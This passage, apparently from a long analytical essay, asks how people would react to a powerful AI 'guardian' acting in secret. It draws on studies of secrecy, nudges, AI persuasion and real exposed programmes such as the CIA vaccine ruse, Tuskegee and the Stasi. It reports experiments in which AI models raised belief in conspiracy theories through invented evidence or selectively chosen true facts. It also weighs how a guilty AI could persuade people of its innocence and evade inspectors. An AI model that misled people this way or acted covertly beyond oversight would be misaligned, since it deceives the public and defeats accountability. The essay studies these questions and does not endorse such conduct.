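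In the first two experiments, secrecy lowered approval by about 0.6 points before participants knew whether the operation had succeeded. Once they knew, secrecy mattered much less. In the first experiment, a failed operation scored 3.2 if the government had been open about it and 3.0 if it had been secret, while a successful one scored 4.4 if open and 4.2 if secret. Across the three experiments, success mattered 2.5 to 6.5 times as much as secrecy.

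Myrick expected people to object more to secrecy when the government used soldiers or when most of the public opposed the intervention, but she found no good evidence for either. Whether secrecy had a purpose did seem to matter. In the third experiment, the government kept the secret even though military experts agreed that secrecy would make no difference to the outcome. This lowered approval by about 0.9 points before participants knew the result, and by about 0.5 afterwards. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* reports a similar distinction. People generally disliked secret talks, but they were more willing to accept them if the talks involved sensitive information or if secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less willing if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. A guardian that still kept a forty-year-old flood secret would be using the kind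 of secrecy people like least.

Myrick's participants knew how the operation had turned out, so the large effect of success may not help a guardian that usually succeeds. Under partial disclosure, the town would mainly see the guardian's failures, because most of its successes would stay secret. Participants were also told that the government had carried out the operation, so their answers show whether people forgive a secret act but provide little evidence about whether they would suspect one.

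Governments already get some credit for secret successes by letting unnamed officials tell reporters part of the story. *Unnamed but Reassuring (2024)* found in two survey experiments that such hints raised support for military action because people inferred that the policy was working. A guardian's spokesmen could hint in the same way at disasters it had averted. People couldn't check these claims, so the hints would work just as well for a guardian that had averted nothing.

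### Learning about a nudge before or after

A guardian might seldom need to do anything as dramatic as jamming a gate when it could delay a ferry or move a warning to the top of an engineer's inbox. Policymakers call this a nudge, a change in how people encounter a choice that steers them without banning anything or paying them. The most common kind is a default, an option that applies unless people pick another. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that nudges "work best in the dark", and researchers have tested this by telling some people about the nudge and not others.

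Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed these experiments and found that disclosure rarely changed what people chose. In one exception, disclosing a default that encouraged people to give part of a 50-cent bonus to charity reduced the share who gave from 62 to 50 per cent. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 23 publications and found that disclosure, if anything, made nudges work better. That improvement disappeared when they kept only the studies that included a group with no nudge. Disclosure also had no overall effect on how people felt about the nudge or whoever was behind it, so the safer conclusion is that it does little harm.

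People may resent a nudge less if they are told about it beforehand. In some of the experiments that Michaelsen reviewed, telling people in advance did not change their opinion of the nudger. In others, people thought worse of the nudger when they found out afterwards. This weakly supports Pozen's expectation that a deep secret causes more outrage when it comes out. It is therefore also a weak reason to announce a guardian early if the secret is likely to come out anyway.

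Nearly all the behavioural experiments tested open rule on a very small scale, with a message telling people about the particular nudge in front of them. Under partial disclosure, people would know that the guardian nudges but not when, so these experiments don't show whether people would mind its nudges. Michaelsen notes that a government could instead disclose its general use of nudges in public records without pointing out each one, but researchers have hardly tested this.

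Many participants also didn't take in the message. In several studies, about half or fewer correctly answered a simple multiple-choice question about it, so some may have felt no resentment because they hadn't noticed anything to resent. The stakes were usually low, and 88 per cent of the effects that Bruns and colleagues combined came from defaults. Few people would resent having a box ticked for them, but they might well resent a more serious consequence, such as a ferry leaving without their mother.

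### How an AI talks people out of conspiracy beliefs

Partial disclosure would matter less if somebody could correct the false suspicions it produced. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with an AI substantially lowered conspiracy belief for at least two months. Researchers had previously assumed that argument had little effect on committed believers. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tries to explain the effect.

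In two experiments, Americans described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it, then rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. An AI model argued against the theory, starting from the participant's own reasons, and the participant rated it again. The first experiment included 1,290 believers and the second 903. Their initial ratings averaged just over 80.

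| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| Ordinary conversation, in which the AI tries to persuade | 10.9 |
| Same, but participants know it will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Same, but presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its answers short | 13.8 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
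| *Second experiment* | |
| Ordinary conversation | 14.6 |
| One message written for the participant, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

The AI reduced belief by about two-thirds less when it could not use evidence or reasoning and turned instead to stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. No other change clearly weakened the effect, although the first experiment could have detected only differences of roughly half the effect or more. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also analysed what the AI had said, and found that belief fell more when it offered more factual rebuttals and used more sources, but not when it was friendlier.

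Trust in AI helped reduce belief a little, but it wasn't necessary. Across three pooled experiments, belief fell by an estimated 10.7 points more than in the comparison group, even among people whose trust in AI was well below average. Believers whose friends shared the theory also changed their minds. A guardian might therefore expect people who dislike it to still listen to a good argument.

Most participants remained believers, however. In the second experiment's ordinary conversation, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, and 23 per cent of those who had started above the midpoint ended below it. There is also a great deal of public evidence about these theories, so the AI could explain how hot the steel in the Twin Towers became, or why the flag on the Moon seemed to wave.

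A guardian's spokesman could describe the rain and the rusty gate in the same detail, but under partial disclosure he could say nothing about where the guardian was or what it did that day. On the question the town cares about most, he would be rather like the AI that had to persuade without facts.

### How an AI talks people into them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether conversations with an AI can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

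The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. It raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version, with safeguards, had almost the same effect (11.9 up and 12.9 down). In both experiments, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than the arguments against it. They also thought the AI that promoted conspiracies was about as unbiased as the one that debunked them.

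In the third experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief about as much as before (11.0 points) but raised it by only 4.6 points. In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often it argued against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64 per cent of the standard version's effect. It misled people with true statements by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Fact-checking a guardian's statements one at a time would therefore not be enough to show that it was honest about the dam.

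The fourth experiment compared four of the most advanced models at the time and allowed them all to invent evidence. When asked to promote a conspiracy, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, xAI's Grok 4 by 20.9 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory anyway, and belief fell by 14.0 points. So developers can build a persuasive AI that largely refuses to mislead, but participants could not have told from a single conversation whether they were talking to one.

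Some of the findings are more reassuring. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it. People also seem more careful in public than in private, so an AI spreading a false accusation would convince people more easily than it would get them to repeat it. In the last experiment, participants drafted social media posts about the theory. The share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points after an AI argued against the theory, and rose by at most about 9 points, depending on the model, after an AI argued for it.

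Corrections also worked. After the first experiment's misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had deceived them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending below its starting level. This is good news if the correcting AI is honest, but many participants had now changed their minds twice in one sitting, each time in the direction an AI had argued for.

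### When the suspect is the best persuader

If the guardian offered to talk to anyone in the town who suspected it, it would probably convince many of them, because it would know far more than GPT-5.2 and argue better. Telling them in advance that it meant to change their minds might make little difference.

The guardian would probably convince people of its innocence whether or not it had jammed the gate. A woman who lost her house in the flood might leave the conversation sure that it was innocent, then realise that a guilty guardian would have left her just as sure. Her new confidence would therefore be no evidence about the dam. She ought to return to her earlier view, changing it only for facts she can check without the guardian's help. Few people could do this, because an argument that has convinced you doesn't feel like something to set aside.

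She could also refuse to talk to the guardian, which would protect her from being misled. But it might be telling the truth, and if she always ignored it, she would also ignore its warning about the next flood. Officials would have a similar problem with opinion polls. If suspicion fell sharply after the guardian began talking to people, officials couldn't tell whether the public had learned something or had simply been persuaded.

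The experiments on AI persuasion don't quite cover this case, because the AI in them was never under suspicion. An AI that argues that the Moon landings happened has no obvious stake in the answer. People might resist much more if the AI were the suspect, and the version in which participants knew that the AI was meant to persuade them tests this only mildly. Researchers could test it better by having an AI defend itself, or the company that made it, against an accusation that is true for half of the participants and false for the rest. If it reassured both halves equally, people should give its denials no weight.

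A better policy might be for the guardian to keep quiet and let other people make the case. A single written message had about 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand think that humans might do as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence. The dam's engineers could write a leaflet with photographs of the rusted gate, and doubters could inspect the gate themselves. The leaflet would show that rust was enough to explain the failure, but it could not show that the guardian had done nothing to speed up the rusting.

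Correction also works only on false accusations. If a guardian could have stopped the flood but allowed it, an honest AI could not deny that, and under partial disclosure the guardian's reason might be secret.

### Inspectors who can see what the public can't

A few trusted people could also read the guardian's record and tell everyone else whether the guardian is innocent. Democracies oversee their intelligence agencies in a similar way. Myrick cites the political scientist Michael Colaresi, who argues that a democracy can keep secrets safely if oversight bodies can hold its leaders to account afterwards.

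But inspectors could not clear the guardian of disasters one by one, because their silence about the rest would reveal its real operations, just as the guardian's own silence would. They could more safely confirm a yearly total, for example that the guardian had caused three of the year's four hundred disasters and had a lawful reason each time. People would have more reason to believe that figure from inspectors than from the guardian itself.

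None of the experiments above included an inspector, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether people would believe one. The studies by Travers and colleagues give some hope, because if people think better of a decision that rests on secret information, they may also respect the verdict of somebody who has read the secret file. The AI conversations give reason for doubt, because facts changed people's minds much more than anything else did, and an inspector has to leave most of the facts out. She can say she has read the record and found nothing wrong, but people would have to trust her without seeing the evidence.

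People would also have to believe that the guardian couldn't fool the inspector. If she never found anything wrong, some would take it as proof that the guardian was innocent. Others would decide that she was an accomplice, which could put her in danger because she would be much easier to harm than the guardian. An inspector who sometimes criticised the guardian in public would probably be more believable, but would do some damage to the guardian's reputation.

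A small change to the Flight 800 experiment would test part of this. Some participants could read the censored documents with a note from an independent inspector, who says that she has read all the censored text and that none of it concerns the cause of the crash. If their belief in the conspiracy fell to the level of people who had read the complete documents, inspectors could offset much of the effect of secrecy. If it stayed as high as among people who had read the government's own note, participants would be trusting the inspector no more than they trust officials.

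## What followed when real secret programmes were revealed

The experiments on secrecy measured what people thought a few minutes after reading something, but when a real secret comes out, people may change what they do for years. In the best-studied cases, everybody already knew about the body responsible, such as the CIA, so these cases most resemble partial disclosure with one operation exposed. They are weaker evidence about full concealment, because they did not reveal a powerful actor that nobody knew existed.

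### A fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In the summer of 2010, the CIA began to suspect that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad. To make sure, it wanted to compare DNA from the children there with DNA from his sister, who had died in Boston that year. It recruited a senior Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired junior health workers without telling them what the work was for. In March 2011, the workers began giving hepatitis B vaccine to children in a poor part of the city, and a few weeks later they moved to the suburb where the compound stood. A nurse reportedly got inside, though it is still unclear whether anybody obtained the DNA. American forces killed bin Laden on 2 May, and on 11 July The Guardian revealed the ruse.

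Vaccination already faced opposition in Pakistan, where a Taliban leader had falsely claimed on his radio show that the polio campaign was a plot by Jews and Christians to make Muslims impotent. After Afridi's work for the CIA became public in July 2011, the Pakistani Taliban could also cite a real case. They accused health workers of spying for the CIA, and in June 2012 they issued a religious ruling against polio drops that mentioned Afridi by name.

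Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, estimated how this affected vaccination. They compared children by date of birth, since the parents of a baby born after July 2011 made every decision about vaccines after the news, while the parents of a child born well before had already decided about the first doses. Because much else changed in Pakistan at the time, they also compared districts by how many people had voted in 2008 for an alliance of Islamist parties with close ties to the Taliban. If the news and the propaganda mattered, vaccination should have fallen most where the alliance was popular.

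Vaccination fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts at the 90th percentile of support for the Islamist parties, relative to districts at the 10th. In a 2019 draft, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann gave a lower range, 12 to 20 per cent, because they compared districts whose support differed by only one standard deviation. The draft used records for 18,650 children aged two or under, and counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer had seen the vaccination card.

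Distrust extended well beyond the CIA. The agency had used one vaccine in one city, but afterwards fewer children across much of the country got their first doses against polio, measles, and diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In the strongly Islamist districts, parents of sick children also became less likely to consult a doctor and more likely to go to a spiritual healer, a homeopath or a chemist. Trust in the civil service fell by 7.6 percentage points more in the provinces with higher Islamist support, though this figure is shaky because it compares only a few provinces in 2005 and 2013.

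The drop was also about 3 points larger for girls than for boys. One Taliban rumour was that the vaccines would sterilise Muslim girls. Nothing in the Guardian's report supported this, but some parents seem to have decided that since the Taliban were right about the spies, they might be right about sterilisation too. In a 2021 summary, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann estimated that each standard deviation increase in support for Islamists was associated with 0.8 extra polio cases per district, enough to double the average.

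### The revelation and the people who used it

These estimates combine the effects of the news and the Taliban's campaign. The two are hard to separate because both were probably strongest in the same places.

Some of the evidence suggests that the news did little by itself. In the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination hardly changed, although people there could read about the ruse too. Vaccination also fell mainly in districts where many people don't trust or follow the mainstream media. Those people would have been less likely to get the story from a newspaper, and more likely to get it from a preacher or an illegal radio station.

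The Taliban had been attacking vaccines for years, but that propaganda doesn't seem to have been enough to cause the fall either. Among children born too early for the news to matter, vaccination was not falling any faster in Islamist districts than elsewhere. The largest falls were among babies born soon after July 2011. Children who get a first polio dose mostly get it within three months of birth, so many of these parents must have decided well before the June 2012 ruling.

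The most likely explanation is that a true story and an organisation ready to exploit it were both needed to turn people away from vaccines. But people who voted for Islamist parties may already have been angrier with America, in which case some of them would have turned away from vaccines even without the Taliban.

Fear of the Taliban probably explains less. Attackers killed about seventy health workers, but the killings began in July 2012, as the study period ended, and most were in tribal areas the study left out. Vaccination drives also did not become rarer in Islamist districts.

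The effect was weaker for children born after the middle of 2012. Around that time, vaccinators began working with religious leaders and carrying phones with videos and books that declared the vaccines lawful. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think this may have helped, though they couldn't test it. The effect on new babies was therefore strongest for about a year, and those born during that year continued to have lower vaccination rates.

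A guardian would also have rivals who wanted people to distrust it. Suppose it once used a flood warning to empty a valley so that it could search a house there. If this came out, its rivals could bring it up at every later warning, and families who already listened to them would be the most likely to stay at home and drown. The guardian could reduce this risk by announcing that it never uses warnings, medicines or rescue services as cover, which would reveal very little to its enemies. The CIA did something similar, but late. After the deans of twelve American schools of public health protested in January 2013, the White House announced that the agency had pledged not to use vaccination programmes as cover.

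### Tuskegee

In 1932, the US Public Health Service began to observe about 600 poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, two-thirds of whom had syphilis. Doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" but withheld treatment, even after penicillin became the standard treatment in the 1940s. The Associated Press exposed the study in July 1972. By then, dozens of the men's wives and children had caught the disease.

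Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, asked whether the 1972 news led other Black men to avoid doctors. They reasoned that the men who most resembled the victims would react most, and tested this by combining three comparisons: before and after 1972, Black men against white men and Black women, and places near Tuskegee against places further away. They looked at people aged 45 to 74 because younger people mostly see a doctor for injuries or childbirth, when even a suspicious patient has little choice.

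*The Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis* (Alsan, Wanamaker and Hardeman, 2019), a later summary, reports that Black men's contacts with outpatient doctors, including visits, fell by about 22 per cent in 1973–77 and their death rate rose by about 7 per cent, with larger effects closer to Tuskegee. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, from 10.5 to 33.4 per cent for the contacts and from 2.6 to 11.6 per cent for the deaths. The 2016 paper estimated the loss at up to 1.4 years of life for a Black man of 45, about 35 per cent of the gap in life expectancy between Black and white men in 1980.

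That is a very large effect for a news story, and critics have doubted it from the start. The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* pointed out that a circle drawn around Tuskegee almost exactly covers the Deep South, where Black men's health could have suffered for many other reasons. It also doubted that Black men would have kept their fears from Black women. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because if women became suspicious too, comparing men with them would understate the effect.

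Alsan and Wanamaker had partly anticipated the point about geography. They found similar results when they looked only within the South. They also reran the analysis as if the scandal had happened in each of the other areas in their data, and Tuskegee gave a stronger result than 92 to 98 per cent of them. At the lower figure, though, about one in twelve of the other areas gave a result at least as strong.

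There is less evidence on trust itself. It comes from a 1998 survey in which Black men who lived nearer Tuskegee were more suspicious of doctors. Without a similar survey from before 1972, nobody can tell whether that pattern is older than the scandal.

Robert Kaestner (2024), in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, re-examined the data and rejected Alsan and Wanamaker's finding altogether. He agrees that such a study could plausibly have made Black people mistrust medicine, but concludes that Alsan and Wanamaker relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and that there is no credible evidence that the study's exposure raised Black men's mortality. Until that dispute is settled, it would be unwise to attribute thousands of deaths to the exposure. The claim that the scandal damaged trust is easier to believe, though harder to quantify.

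Surveys also suggest that people can be suspicious without refusing to cooperate. Claudio (2007), in *Environmental Justice*, describes a survey of more than 1,000 Black, white and Hispanic residents of four American cities. Black respondents were 1.8 times as likely as white ones to fear taking part in medical research, but just as willing to do it (only about 30 per cent of all respondents were). Another analysis from the same project, *Identifying the Tuskegee Syphilis Study*, concluded that more people have a vague impression of having heard about such an event than can name it or give details. Forty years after a guardian sacrificed a town, people might likewise remember only that it had once done something terrible to somebody, and the guardian would find that memory very hard to correct, even by publishing its files.

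If Alsan and Wanamaker are even partly right, people came to distrust family doctors who had never heard of the study. The distrust was greatest among those who could imagine themselves as the victims. In the guardian's case, that might be people in other poor towns below old dams, while people in richer towns could read the same report and feel safe.

One experiment suggests how to repair the damage. Alsan and two other colleagues randomly assigned Black men in Oakland, California, to doctors of different races. Those with a Black doctor were 18 percentage points more likely to choose preventive care, and the difference was greatest among the men who trusted medicine least. Someone from the valley might therefore persuade people there to heed a flood warning when the guardian could not.

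### Informers nobody could name

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, was much closer to permanent partial disclosure. Everybody knew that it existed and that it relied on informers, but not who they were. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 informers. The informers were ordinary people who kept their jobs and friends while secretly reporting on them. They made up 0.84 per cent of the population, so somebody who suspected every acquaintance would have been wrong more than 99 times in 100. But somebody with 120 acquaintances would, on average, have known one informer.

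Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, tested whether people who had lived among more informers trusted others less after German reunification. They compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, because a simple comparison of counties could mislead if the Stasi had sent more informers to places that were already unusual. East Germany was highly centralised, but the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how to watch their territory, so similar counties a few miles apart could have quite different numbers of informers. The researchers then used only the part of the difference that reflected the district's general practice, in case a county had attracted extra informers for reasons of its own.

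| Effect of one standard deviation more informers (about 14 per 10,000 people) | Size |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Political engagement | 0.18 standard deviations lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | 84 euros lower |

The fall in trust is small and depends on the method. Across all counties, without the border comparison, people who had lived among more informers trusted strangers slightly more. Lichter and colleagues take this as a sign that the Stasi put more informers in places where trust was already high. That is plausible, but the reversal is a reason for some caution about the fall in trust. The falls in political interest and in the intention to vote are more consistent across methods.

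These people became less trusting of strangers in general, most of whom had never informed on anybody. This spillover is particularly damaging because it affects people they might otherwise cooperate with. They also became less interested in politics and voted less, which looks like passivity.

The damage seems to have come more from living with the Stasi than from later learning how large it had been. Turnout was already lower in heavily watched areas in the 1990 elections, before East Germans could first ask to see their files in 1992. The timing is less clear for trust in strangers, which the survey first measured in 2003. By then many people had read their files, and some had presumably found reports by a friend in them.

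Political interest and engagement stayed lower until the early 2000s, then partly recovered. The effects were smaller for people born in 1974 or later, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

Every county had a Stasi office or was under one, so the study compares more informers with fewer. It can't show how East Germans would have behaved with no secret police at all, which is the comparison that matters most for a guardian. The Stasi also kept people out of university, blocked their promotions and spread damaging stories about them, and some of the lost trust may come from that harm rather than from suspicion. Lichter and colleagues found much the same effects after allowing for differences in arrests, but arrests were only one of the Stasi's methods.

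Still, the study suggests that how a guardian collects its information matters. People may resent being watched through cameras, but they have no reason to suspect their neighbours. If the guardian has secret human helpers, anyone might be one, and innocent people will lose friends who suspect them. A guardian could probably do without such helpers much more easily than the Stasi.

### The Church Committee's mailbag

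In 1975, Senator Frank Church of Idaho led a 15-month investigation into the American intelligence agencies. His committee documented at least eight CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro, the FBI's spying on Martin Luther King, and an illegal CIA surveillance programme inside the United States. Other committees exposed the CIA's experiments with drugs.

The historian Kathryn Olmsted, writing for E-International Relations, describes the public's letters to Church. Some people asked him to find out whether the CIA had tried to assassinate foreign rulers, which it had. Others asked whether it had put mind-control drugs in New York's water supply, or was using alien technology to control them through their televisions. Olmsted's point is that nobody could tell which suspicions were true by how silly they sounded, since one of the CIA's real ideas was to kill Castro with an exploding seashell.

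The letters illustrate how suspicion can spread from one event to others. They accuse an agency that had done wrong, but mostly of things it had not done.

Olmsted thinks the disclosures deepened Americans' distrust of their government. Letters to a senator aren't enough to establish how common this was, and in polls, trust fell mostly before the committee existed. In the American National Election Studies, the share of Americans who said they trusted the government to do right most of the time or always fell from 77 per cent in 1964 to 36 per cent in late 1974, a few weeks before the committee was set up. By 1978 it was about 30 per cent. Vietnam and Watergate had caused most of the decline.

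Belief in a conspiracy to kill President Kennedy grew a good deal. In 1966, Gallup found that 50 per cent of Americans thought more than one person was involved, and by the end of 1976, 81 per cent did. The revelations about Castro may well have contributed, since people more readily suspect an agency of killing one head of government if it has plotted to kill another. But American network television also showed the amateur film of the shooting for the first time in 1975, and other things could have changed opinion in the ten years between the polls.

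The CIA had tried to stop this kind of suspicion much earlier. In a secret memo of 1967, an official complained that theories about the assassination were harming the agency's reputation, and recommended using its "propaganda assets" to answer the critics. The memo later became public, and people who believe that the CIA popularised the phrase "conspiracy theory" to silence critics now often cite it. Secretly correcting a false belief is risky because the effort looks like a confession if people discover it, so a guardian would do better to argue its case openly.

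Olmsted is also struck by how little changed. In her view, the only substantive reform was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which officials evaded after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That seems a little harsh, since President Ford banned political assassinations in 1976 and both houses of Congress set up permanent committees to oversee intelligence. But most citizens would never see these reforms working. People had learned of shocking abuses and could not easily tell whether they had stopped, which would tend to keep them suspicious.

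Scientific American's *State Secrecy Explains the Origins of the ‘Deep State’ Conspiracy Theory* argues that suspicion that began in these years later spread from the CIA to officials in general. It starts with *The Invisible Government*, a 1964 book by the journalists David Wise and Thomas Ross, which claimed that the CIA sometimes acted outside the control of elected leaders. A New Orleans prosecutor used the book in the late 1960s when he accused a local man, Clay Shaw, of helping to murder Kennedy. The jury acquitted Shaw in under an hour. In 1991, Oliver Stone's film *JFK* made the failed prosecution famous and used the phrase "invisible government" in its closing speech. In a 2018 poll, most American voters said they believed in a "deep state" of unelected officials who secretly run the country.

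This opinion article has no before-and-after measurements. It would be rash to blame the CIA for all of the change between 1964 and 2018, because so much else happened in those years. The article's clearest warning is the case of Shaw, who went on trial for murder partly because the CIA really did have secrets.

### Before and after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing that it collected the telephone records of millions of Americans. Most people who followed the news already knew that the agency existed and spied on some people, but they now learned that it was also collecting records about them.

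Americans seem to have turned against the programme more than against the agency. In polls by the Pew Research Center, approval of the data collection fell from 50 per cent in July 2013 to 40 per cent in January 2014. Opinion of the agency barely moved, with 54 per cent favourable in October 2013 and 51 per cent in early 2015. Both polls on the agency came after the leak, so they can't show how much goodwill it had already lost by October 2013.

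Some people also became more careful. In *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (2015), Pew reported that 34 per cent of those who had heard of the programmes said they had taken at least one step to hide information from the government. Many of them may only have changed a privacy setting.

Records of behaviour are better evidence of self-censorship. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism. Visits dropped suddenly after June 2013, and the longer trend also turned downwards. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people made fewer Google searches for words they thought might get them into trouble with the American government. The Wikipedia result is less certain because interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news,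 but the two studies used different data and both found a decline.

Reading an encyclopaedia is legal, and Wikipedia was not running the surveillance, so this harm fell on a bystander. People watched by a guardian with worldwide cameras might similarly avoid reading about the guardian, which would leave them worse at judging it.

None of this is evidence that Americans began to blame the agency for unrelated misfortunes. Higher conspiracy mentality scores wouldn't show it either, because the usual questionnaire covers government surveillance.

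### Files opened on purpose

Governments sometimes publish old secrets in the hope of reducing suspicion. The longest-running attempt is the release of files on Kennedy's assassination. After Stone's film, Congress passed a law in 1992 to open them, and a review board released a vast number of documents over the following years. Gallup found that 77 per cent of Americans believed in a conspiracy in 1992 and 81 per cent did in 2001. The figure then fell to 61 per cent in 2013 and was 65 per cent in 2023.

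So belief did not fall quickly, despite a great deal of openness. The files may have contributed to the later fall, but so may the deaths of Americans who remembered 1963. There is no comparison group of Americans without the files, and belief might have risen further if the files had stayed closed.

The law also required everything to be released by October 2017 unless the president objected. Presidents Trump and Biden both postponed part of the release. This is an awkward precedent for a guardian that promised to open each file after thirty years, because a missed deadline gives people a new reason for suspicion. They would reasonably ask what was so bad that it had to wait.

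In March 2025, the Trump administration released tens of thousands of pages on the Kennedy assassination, many of them already public with passages blacked out. Much of the redacted text concerned the CIA's ordinary secrets rather than the shooting. According to a 1961 memo, for example, almost half of the political officers in American embassies were really working for the CIA. Officials had been protecting sources and methods, as they had said, but for decades it looked as if they were protecting a murderer. Releasing files can harm bystanders even after sixty years. This release exposed the Social Security numbers of living people, including former congressional staff.

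Gallup's 2023 figure of 65 per cent is a useful baseline for that release, but a single later poll would be weak evidence of the release's effect. Researchers would learn more from an experiment in which some people read the newly uncovered passages, others read the same pages still redacted, and everyone then says who they think killed Kennedy. It would show how people react when they see that the hidden words were real but mostly irrelevant, which the Flight 800 documents could not show because their redactions covered no text.

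A secret American programme helped create the false belief that unidentified flying objects were alien spacecraft. In the 1950s, the CIA began flying the U-2 spy plane far higher than most people thought any aircraft could go, and airline pilots reported bright objects above them. According to a 1997 study by the CIA's historian, Gerald Haines, Air Force investigators knew that some of these were U-2s but told the public they were ice crystals or other natural effects. Haines thought that secret flights accounted for more than half of all reports from the late 1950s and the 1960s, though other researchers have disputed that share. Witnesses who doubted the ice crystal explanation were right that officials were lying to them, but some wrongly concluded that the officials were hiding alien spacecraft.

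In June 2021, American intelligence officials published a short report on 144 recent UFO sightings, mostly by military pilots, and said they could explain only one, a deflating balloon. In a Gallup poll the following month, 41 per cent of Americans thought that some UFOs were alien spacecraft, up from 33 per cent in 2019. The polls can't show that the report caused the rise, and newspapers had been covering the sightings heavily for months, but an official admission of ignorance could plausibly have raised belief. A guardian's inspectors might face the same problem if they published an honest list of disasters and marked most of them "cause unknown".

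## Societies that lived with a known power acting in secret

Other countries besides East Germany lived for decades with a hidden power that everybody knew about. In Iran, Turkey and Italy, the power was real and had done serious harm. The Freemasons were also real, but mostly harmless. Witches have no secret powers, although many people have been killed for supposedly having them.

### The British hand in Iran

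Foreign governments ran much of Iranian politics from behind the scenes. In *The Paranoid Style in Iranian Politics*, Abrahamian (2009) notes that by the later nineteenth century the shah could not choose his heir without the approval of the British and Russian representatives. In 1907 Britain and Russia divided the country into zones of influence. British officers helped Reza Khan, a colonel who later became shah, seize power in 1921. In 1953 the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, paid army officers to overthrow the elected prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq, who had taken over the British-owned oil company.

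In Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Conspiracy Theories*, the sociologist Ahmad Ashraf describes beliefs that went beyond this record. Iranians blamed the British for famines, a railway, paper money, and the murder of an American consul by a mob at a supposedly miraculous fountain. Some believed that Britain had founded the religious seminary at Qom, and others that it was behind Reza Khan's attempts to suppress the seminary.

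Politicians who opposed the British could still be suspected of working for them. People said that such a politician had put his horse's shoes on backwards, so that his tracks pointed the wrong way. The last shah, who kept his throne because of the 1953 coup, suspected that Mosaddeq had been a British agent. He also told the British ambassador that anyone who lifted Ayatollah Khomeini's beard would find "Made in England" written under his chin. By this reasoning, a councillor in the flooded town who demanded an inquiry into the guardian might be working for it.

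Ashraf finds no sign of conspiracy theories in nineteenth-century Iran, even though foreign powers were already interfering heavily. They appeared in the first quarter of the twentieth century, as the state weakened, foreign armies occupied the country, and students came home from Europe with French and German theories about British plots. People then reinterpreted the previous century as a British plot too, although Russia had been the dominant power for most of it. This suggests that a real hidden power is not enough to produce general suspicion, though earlier theories may have gone unrecorded.

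Neither Ashraf nor Abrahamian has survey figures, but a comic novel gives some idea of how familiar the habit was. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Dāʿī Jān Nāpelʾon* describes Iraj Pezeshkzad's *My Uncle Napoleon* (1973). Its main character, a retired junior officer, once chased some bandits and has come to believe he was fighting the British Empire. When Allied troops occupy Iran in 1941, he is sure the British will punish him for it. His brother-in-law encourages the delusion out of spite. His relatives eventually send an impostor in British uniform to the house, and the old man surrenders his sword and dies on the spot.

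The novel went through eleven reprints by 1978 and became a television series, and "Napoleonism" came to mean general suspiciousness. A large audience evidently recognised the uncle as a familiar type, but they also laughed at him, so many Iranians must have thought the habit absurd, at least in other people.

### Who used the suspicion in Iran

Nearly everyone who held or sought power in Iran made use of the belief that foreigners secretly controlled events there. Iranian notables impressed their rivals by hinting that they knew what the embassies really wanted. Russia, Germany and the Ottoman Empire spread propaganda about British designs. During the campaign against Mosaddeq, MI6 and the CIA invented and spread a rumour that communists were planning to kill him and blame the British. The CIA also forged the memoirs of an exiled revolutionary poet to make people fear a Russian takeover.

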